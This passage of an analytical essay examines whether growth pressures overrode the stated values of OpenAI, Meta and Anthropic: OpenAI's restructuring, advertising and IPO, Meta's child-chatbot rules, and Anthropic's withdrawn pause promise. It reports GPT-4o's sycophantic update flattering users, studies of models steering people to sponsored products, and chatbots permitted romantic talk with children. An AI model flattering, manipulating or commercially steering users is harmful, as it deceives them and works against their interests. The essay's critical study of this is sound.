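The foundation also did well. Under the December 2024 terms, it would reportedly have received a stake worth about $30 billion, less than a quarter of what it got. If it still held 26 percent at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its stake would be worth about $220 billion, though sales of new shares reduce that percentage. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks.

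The need for capital explains why OpenAI admitted investors in 2019 better than it explains the later changes. Microsoft committed about $13 billion while investors' returns were still capped. Up to $20 billion of SoftBank's investment depended on restructuring, which is a large sum, but OpenAI would still have had investors without it.

Critics argue that OpenAI removed each limit on profit when it became binding. The profit cap fits this pattern best. OpenAI was worth $500 billion when it abolished the cap. If later share sales had not diluted investors' stakes, one bought at a valuation below $5 billion would by then have reached a cap of 100 times its cost. Lower caps would have applied sooner. On the same assumption, a stake bought at a valuation of $20 billion with a nine-fold cap would have reached its limit at $180 billion. OpenAI had not paid out profits on this scale, so the caps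 had not yet cost investors cash, but they would still have lowered the price that a new investor was willing to pay.

Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that investors and employees could have received under all the caps together, and V the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small earlier stake, reportedly about 2 percent, and the new warrant, the old terms gave it V − C and the new ones give it 0.26 × V. The old terms were better when

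V − C > 0.26 × V, or V > 1.35 × C.

If C were $1 trillion, the foundation would be better off under the new structure unless OpenAI produced more than about $1.35 trillion. Above that amount, the public would have lost by the exchange, and the loss would grow with every further dollar. The cap was meant for outcomes that large. OpenAI has published neither C nor the size of the warrant, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation properly.

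The foundation's money now depends on OpenAI's share price, which is another drawback that its wealth doesn't offset. Not For Private Gain points out that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better. The foundation also supplies the committee that can halt a release.

Other steps fit the critics' account less well. OpenAI gave up the nonprofit's exclusive right to govern AGI before it claimed to have built any, so that limit had not yet restricted the company. The nonprofit kept part of its control after investors had pressed for a restructuring, and two attorneys general had insisted on most of what it kept. The superalignment promise, which no outsider could enforce, lasted less than a year.

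Removing the cap is also the strongest evidence that growth incentives overrode OpenAI's stated values. OpenAI had described the cap as protection against its own temptation to deploy dangerous systems, and by 2025 its systems were more capable, so the danger had not shrunk. OpenAI would answer that more capital advances the mission and that the foundation's veto guards against recklessness more directly. That is a reasonable defense of the new structure as a whole, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not have combined the veto with a higher cap. OpenAI did announce the change before making it, and two public officials examined it, so it received more scrutiny than Google's decision to drop its ban on weapons.

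### The planned share offering

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The draft's contents remained secret, so OpenAI had not yet told public investors in a formal offering document how it ranks its mission against their returns. *OpenAIが上場準備へ「すべての人にAGIを」* (Raymond, 2026) describes a plan that OpenAI published the same day, which repeats the mission and allows for an internationally coordinated slowdown in AI development if the risks require one. Such a plan is easy to write, and statements in a prospectus carry more weight because investors can sue if they are materially misleading.

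Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". Raymond takes this as an admission that shareholders' demands for growth would conflict with some of its plans. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, gives a simpler reason for waiting, that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Later events fit Dina's explanation better. By December, OpenAI had moved the offering to the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in its September target of $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

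American rules require a company to make its registration statement public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The section on risks is the part to check. If OpenAI plainly warns buyers there that its foundation may halt a profitable model for safety reasons, they will have little ground for complaint when it does.

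## ChatGPT and Meta AI: engagement and advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT already puts OpenAI under some of the pressures that shaped Facebook's News Feed. By August 2026 more than a billion people were using it every week, and those on the free and cheapest plans could see ads. Facebook's software chose among posts that other people had written, whereas OpenAI trains the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Rewarding that model for pleasing users can therefore change what it writes.

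### How training on approval led to flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. Then it uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals cover different aims, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. With only two signals, the calculation would be

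reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on users' approval. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.1, the frank answer earns 0.76 and the flattering one 0.54, so training favors frankness. If w is 0.5, they earn 0.60 and 0.70, and training favors flattery. The switch comes at 0.375. An engineer who raises w to make the product more helpful can cross that line without wanting flattery or noticing it.

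The April update changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials the company looks at thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The trial was therefore a poor check on the new training signal, which also relied on users' approval. OpenAI released the update despite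 the testers' unease because of the "positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches when testers raised concerns, even if user trials looked good.

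Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that November that the warning had been more specific. Employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had complained that the version OpenAI chose was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Users in the trial had also been more likely to come back daily to that version. If that is right, managers had been warned about sycophancy and chose the version that increased return visits, which would come close to overriding the company's stated values for growth. OpenAI's account supports a milder reading, in which the testers objected to the model's style and managers trusted the wrong measure. The testers' original notes would help settle the question. On either reading, withdrawing the update within days counts in OpenAI's favor, though users were mocking the flattery so widely that keeping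 it would also have damaged the company.

### Whether people return to a model that flatters them

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models took the user's side. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed their actions 47 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

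Two experiments then tested the effect on users. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, over eight rounds, with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to either support or criticise them. In these chats, people who got the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the other group and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 percent higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

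The researchers asked participants whether they would return but did not track whether they did. The live experiment also compared the flattering model with a harsh one, which was instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being scolded more than they enjoyed flattery, and a third group with a balanced adviser would have helped separate the two effects. Still, participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so a developer can't count on users to notice flattery and complain about it.

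### What OpenAI says it measures

On 4 August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well". It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That day Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying it was about to reach 700 million weekly users, four times as many as a year earlier.

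A useful product brings people back, so the two aims are compatible. But if people generally behave as they told Cheng and colleagues they would, flattery brings them back too. OpenAI had played down one measure of engagement but kept another that sycophancy can also raise.

OpenAI's later decisions are mixed evidence. Three days after the statement, it released GPT-5, which in its own tests gave sycophantic answers less than 6 percent of the time, down from 14.5 percent. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, then restored the model for paying customers after protests from users attached to it. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

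In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had ordered a push to improve ChatGPT as Google's rival product gained ground, partly through "better use of user signals". Those signals included the one-click feedback that had contributed to the April episode. The Journal reported that training on such feedback had greatly increased daily use, and that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this training. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. By its own count, about 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, so retiring it put little usage at risk.

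The 5 percent target shows that a growth incentive reached the people who design the product, but not that they accepted harm to users to meet it. Altman's order is more serious, because by then he knew what the signal could do. If he believed that the company had fixed the problem, he did not knowingly put growth ahead of users' interests. Results from the same sycophancy test on models trained before and after the order would show whether it had.

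### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that he saw ads as a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). He stated a preference but made no promise. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced its first ads in a post that also called its subscription and business sales "already strong". That description fits poorly with ads being a last resort, although OpenAI did expect heavy losses, which a commentary published by the University of Sydney (2026) puts at $115 billion over five years.

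OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. By 31 August the ads had reached more than 40 countries and a revenue run rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A run rate is recent revenue scaled to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned that much from ads. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* puts the March run rate at $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) connects the announcement with pressure on OpenAI to justify its valuation before it sells shares.

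OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) sets out five principles. People outside the company can check some of them much more fully than others.

| Principle | What OpenAI said | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising supports the mission by making AI more accessible | Very little |
| Answer independence | Ads do not influence answers, and are separate and clearly labeled | Labels and position at a glance; influence only through a controlled comparison |
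| Conversation privacy | Advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data | What advertisers receive, but not how OpenAI handles the data internally |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalization and clear their ad data, and can always find a way to avoid ads | The settings and the ad-free plans |
| Long-term value | OpenAI does not optimize for time spent, and puts trust and user experience above revenue | Almost nothing without internal documents |

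The University of Sydney commentary calls the commitments vague and easy to reinterpret. That criticism is fair for the first and last principles, but the middle three are specific enough that breaking one could embarrass the company and perhaps expose it to a claim of deceptive advertising.

OpenAI has kept its January advertising principles while using more data to choose ads. In January it planned to match ads to the current conversation. By February, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it was also using past chats and past responses to ads, with settings to control this. The February post's summary of "long-term value" left out the line about time spent, but the post referred readers to the January principles, so OpenAI had not withdrawn that line.

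By August advertisers could also target "custom audiences", groups of people they select in advance, and install a pixel, code that sends OpenAI data on what visitors do on the advertiser's website. These tools don't break the privacy promise as OpenAI worded it, because the pixel doesn't show advertisers anyone's conversations. But OpenAI had also promised in February to prevent narrow targeting, and whether custom audiences keep that promise depends on how small OpenAI allows them to be.

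The way OpenAI sells ads also gives it a reason to steer people towards buying, even if it never tries to keep them in ChatGPT longer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes an auction that weights bids by relevance and charges a price based on the runner-up. In a typical auction of this kind, a hotel that bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.0, and loses to one that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9 and scores 2.7. The winner pays about $2.22 a click (2.0 ÷ 0.9), just enough to match the loser's score. This method rewards useful ads as well as high bids, but it also means OpenAI earns more when it learns which conversations lead people to click. Most campaigns now pay for clicks or aim at results such as purchases.

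### Testing whether ads affect the answers

Two groups examined live ads in ChatGPT in the summer of 2026. Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ads were clearly separate from the answers. Yulia Deda's company, SE Ranking, which sells tools for improving websites' visibility in search, sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts on 23 July. About 26 percent of the answers carried an ad, always below the text. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's site as a source in only 3.6 percent of the answers with ads and mentioned the brand in 4.4 percent.

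OpenAI therefore appears to have kept its promises about labels and placement so far. The low citation rate is weaker evidence that ads don't influence answers, because nobody knows how often the same brands would have appeared without the ads. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages. Researchers could run a better test by putting the same questions to free accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the answers name each advertiser. If the rate without ads were 4.4 percent, about 7,400 answers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 5.4 percent. SE Ranking collected several times that many answers in a day.

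Such a test would still miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* makes this objection, noting that users cannot see the training data or later adjustments. Introducing such a bias would be tempting because it is technically easy. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models towards sponsored flights. Most then recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper reports that the most effective user request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models, so users have some defense if they suspect a problem.

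Models can also promote products aggressively. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested models instructed to persuade shoppers. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored products than for the alternatives, and hedged their descriptions of the alternatives. Neither experiment involved ChatGPT's actual ads, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has given its model such instructions.

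OpenAI had said that ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics during its test. Deda found ads on 28.7 percent of healthcare prompts, more than ten times the rate in Google's AI Mode. Her prompts were commercial, so some may have been more about shopping than illness, and many in her politics category were about newspaper subscriptions. The rule also applied only during the test, and OpenAI had not made clear when the test would end. If the rule still applied in July, ads beside questions about a medical condition would have broken it, and checking the prompts would show whether there were any.

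### Paying for free access, and refusing ads

OpenAI justifies advertising by arguing that most people will never pay for ChatGPT and that a mission to benefit everyone has to include them. Benji Shomair, its vice-president of monetization, said at a New York conference that fulfilling the mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business". He ranked user trust first, value to users second and advertisers last, according to AdExchanger, and said OpenAI had refused some of its partners' requests.

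The argument is reasonable, because people who can't afford a subscription benefit from a free service with ads if their alternative is a worse one or none. But ads so far cover little of the cost of free access. An ad revenue run rate of $1 billion across a billion weekly users is about $1 per person per year, while a Go subscriber pays $96. That $1 billion is also less than 5 percent of the average annual loss that OpenAI reportedly expects. Ad revenue per user must rise many times over to support free access on a large scale, and that will test OpenAI's commitment to the fifth principle.

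The burden of advertising may also fall more heavily on poorer users. Lurie and colleagues found that each additional $1,000 of household income associated with an account lowered its odds of getting ads by about 2%, so a $50,000 difference would cut the odds by more than half. They could not tell whether OpenAI's system, the advertisers' choices or the simulated conversations produced the pattern.

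Few users seem ready to leave over ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that 83 percent of 409 poll respondents who used AI tools to find answers said they would keep using free versions with ads. R in the condition for keeping a promise is therefore small for the decision to introduce ads, but it would probably be larger if users learned that advertisers had influenced the answers.

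Anthropic made the opposite promise in February 2026. It said that Claude would carry no sponsored links, that advertisers would not influence its responses, and that it would not promote products users had not asked about. This promise is easier to check than most of OpenAI's principles because a single ad would break it. Anthropic publicised the promise with Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots. According to AdExchanger, Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in February.

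An unscrupulous firm might have made Anthropic's promise to keep Claude ad-free for the publicity. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it gave up less than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would have. It also left itself room to change the policy by saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit it. Forrester expects Claude's ad-free status to be temporary.

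### Meta's rules for conversations with children

Meta can profit from chatbot conversations without putting ads in them. Its official pages do not mention paid placements in Meta AI's answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. But since December 2025, the company has used people's conversations with the assistant to choose which ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. It says it excludes subjects such as religion and health. Longer conversations give Meta more information, so it has a reason to encourage them.

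On 14 August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. They allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, which prohibited content that sexualised children. He admitted that the company had enforced its policy inconsistently.

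Several departments approved the passages, so they are unlikely to be one employee's mistake. The published excerpts show a failure to protect children, but they don't explain why anyone approved the passages, so they don't show that growth was the reason. Evidence about the reason comes from an article Horwitz published in the Wall Street Journal that April, which reported that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen limits on the chatbots. According to employees, he said that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

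Documents from New Mexico's child safety case, which Reuters reported in January 2026, show that Meta's child safety staff objected in early 2024 to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters that were under 18. Notes of a February meeting record that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers but otherwise favored fewer restrictions than staff had proposed, and spoke of choice and non-censorship. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but the product's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Stone said the state had picked its documents selectively, and pointed out that they also showed Zuckerberg opposing explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults.

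Judging by the documents, Meta's leaders probably knew that a less restricted product conflicted with children's safety, and they chose the less restricted product when deciding on parental controls. Instagram's research on teenagers had also given Meta an earlier warning. Growth incentives overrode Meta's stated values only if growth was the reason for that choice. The remark about Snapchat and TikTok suggests it was, but the meeting notes record a different reason, and the leaders could have had both reasons. The case against Meta is stronger than the one against OpenAI over sycophancy, where the known warnings were about a model's manner and the company reversed course within days.

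Meta changed its practice after the Reuters report and the Senate inquiry that followed. At the end of August 2025 it began training its chatbots to avoid romance, self-harm and eating disorders in conversations with teenagers, and limited which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, though they could still use the main assistant. The new version was to include the parental controls Meta had announced in October 2025, about 19 months after the message recording that its managers had refused them.

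## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic should be the hardest case for the critics, because its founders left OpenAI to build a company with more emphasis on safety. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety measures those models required. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026.

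### How the policy worked

The policy was a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models of 2023, which sometimes gave dangerous information but too unreliably to be much use. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

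Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against criminals and other non-state attackers. It could release the model only if expert testers had tried and failed to get the model to help them cause a catastrophe.

A pause would be useful only if Anthropic noticed the danger in time, so it planned to test models during training every three months and whenever their effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test at 99 units, find nothing, and test again at 396, still well short of 600. Once a test triggered, Anthropic would switch on the next level of security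 or, if that wasn't ready, stop training.

Two further promises made the policy look serious. Anthropic said it would manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", and it added in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. The company expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

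### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

By May 2025 the policy had four main thresholds, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) paired with these safeguards:

| What the model can do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 security and limits on use |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet specified |
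| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has controlled the risks from a model with the wrong goals |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This rule is sensible when tests are unreliable, because doubt leads to more protection.

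Anthropic had narrowed its promise to pause in October 2024. Under that version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could first try interim measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking certain answers. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which standard it had failed to meet. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was ready.

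A new footnote reversed the one from 2023. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic's reasoning was that its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

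Anthropic also changed two other commitments shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, reasoning that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. That is plausible, but the standard can't have constrained Anthropic much on employee theft if the company relaxed it so soon before first applying it.

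The rest of ASL-3 did constrain Anthropic. The company built software that screens questions and answers for help with weapons, and applied the safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also reported several small breaches of its policy in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one field to provide the sixfold margin. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either lapse, so disclosing them counts in the company's favor. Anthropic also extended the testing interval to six months.

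### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. The main differences are these:

| | Versions of 2024 and 2025 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training of comparable or stronger models | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Safeguards for the highest thresholds | Specify them before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold | Recommend them to the whole industry, without a promise to follow them alone |
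| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when releasing a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Approval | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |

Both situations involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and that Anthropic's own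 precautions are worse.

Neither duty applies in a close race where one developer is careless, or where Anthropic can't tell how careful the others are. That is probably the most likely situation, and it is the one with the most commercial pressure. Anthropic clarified in April that it was still free to pause in cases where neither duty applies. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a line that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases, which states a value but doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

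The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security and other safeguards, and these are not hard commitments either. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has missed them. It says it publishes the goals because safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The two goals it reported meeting by April were fairly easy: launching some security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

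Anthropic kept several firmer duties. It must maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against weapons misuse, publish the Risk Reports, and admit in them when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. It may not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. An outside party must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but the company needs outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Oxford research institute GovAI welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

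### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

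Anthropic (2026) added that some safeguards are beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models became dangerous enough to need such safeguards, but that American policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

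The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic thought this uncertain evidence was a weak basis for asking other companies or governments to act. It could have defined the ASL-4 safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose. GovAI agrees that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow, though it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

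Critics reply that competition was no surprise, because Anthropic already had powerful rivals in 2023, when it wrote a footnote specifically to avoid a race to the bottom. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an insider who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to be tempted, and the ropes would have been useless if he could have untied them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had benefited from others relying on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. When Mowshowitz's post appeared on LessWrong, a reader fairly asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

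The argument against pausing alone is weaker than it looks, because the October 2024 footnote already addressed most of it. Under that footnote, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless a rival was passing a threshold recklessly. Version 3.0 requires a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, so the company is no longer bound by its promise when it is uncertain about its rivals.

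The argument about governments is better. If one company can't build a safeguard alone, a promise to wait for it could mean stopping indefinitely, and the old footnote allowed an exception only if a rival behaved badly. But that would have justified a narrower change. Anthropic could have kept promising to pause for any safeguard it could build alone, and made an exception for those that need a government.

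### Whether the change was open, early and permitted

Anthropic did not hide the change, since it published the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, but it presented the change in softened terms. The announcement never uses the word "pause", and the company's version history offers marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but not for the rewrite. In October 2024 Anthropic had also promised to update the public version of the policy before any changes took effect. Same-day publication kept that promise narrowly at best, and version 3.0 explicitly allows it.

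The company says it acted before reaching the higher levels, and there is no public evidence that it had a model whose training the old rules would have stopped. But its models were getting close to the thresholds. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the entry-level researcher threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place and was writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The threshold after that required safeguards that nobody had specified.

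The timing of the withdrawal is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. No outsider could enforce the promise, so L in the condition for keeping a promise was close to zero, and only R, the loss of customers and staff, deterred Anthropic from breaking it. Withdrawing a promise openly damages a firm's reputation less than breaking it, so an unscrupulous firm would withdraw it shortly before it became hard to keep, but so would an honest firm that had come to think the promise unwise.

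Anthropic has since kept adjusting the threshold for automated AI research. In April it clarified that AI must double the overall pace of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely keep progress steady. If the pace would have halved without the tools but holds steady with them, the tools have doubled it, yet the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a sudden acceleration. But both clarifications make the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made them while its models were improving quickly.

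Anthropic had said that the original policy would evolve, and its board could amend it after consulting the Trust. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had expected from the beginning to revise the policy rapidly (City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*). But the 2023 text gave readers good reason to expect smaller changes. Anthropic had written that most updates would be incremental, and the only large loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. It claimed no such emergency in February 2026, writing that the situation it feared, in which a lone pause makes the world less safe, "has not yet arisen".

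So Anthropic withdrew a commitment but did not break it. It is harder to establish whether growth incentives overrode its stated values. The danger the promise was meant to address had grown, and the fear of falling behind rivals is a growth incentive, as it was when Google dropped its ban on weapons. But no internal document has emerged in which Anthropic weighed revenue against safety, and its leaders may sincerely believe that the world is safer with Anthropic among the top AI developers. The evidence is much weaker than it is for Meta's revenue limit on removing scam ads.

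### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two main rivals had already given themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind went further in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

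OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three because a rival must release something before OpenAI can invoke it. Google DeepMind named no such event, and Anthropic no longer needs one. If every developer makes its caution depend on that of the others, all may stay careful because the rest are, or all may relax because each expects the rest to, and either outcome can sustain itself. Some company has to be careful first, without a guarantee that the others will follow, and Anthropic offered to do that in 2023.

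### Revenue, users' conversations and money from the Gulf

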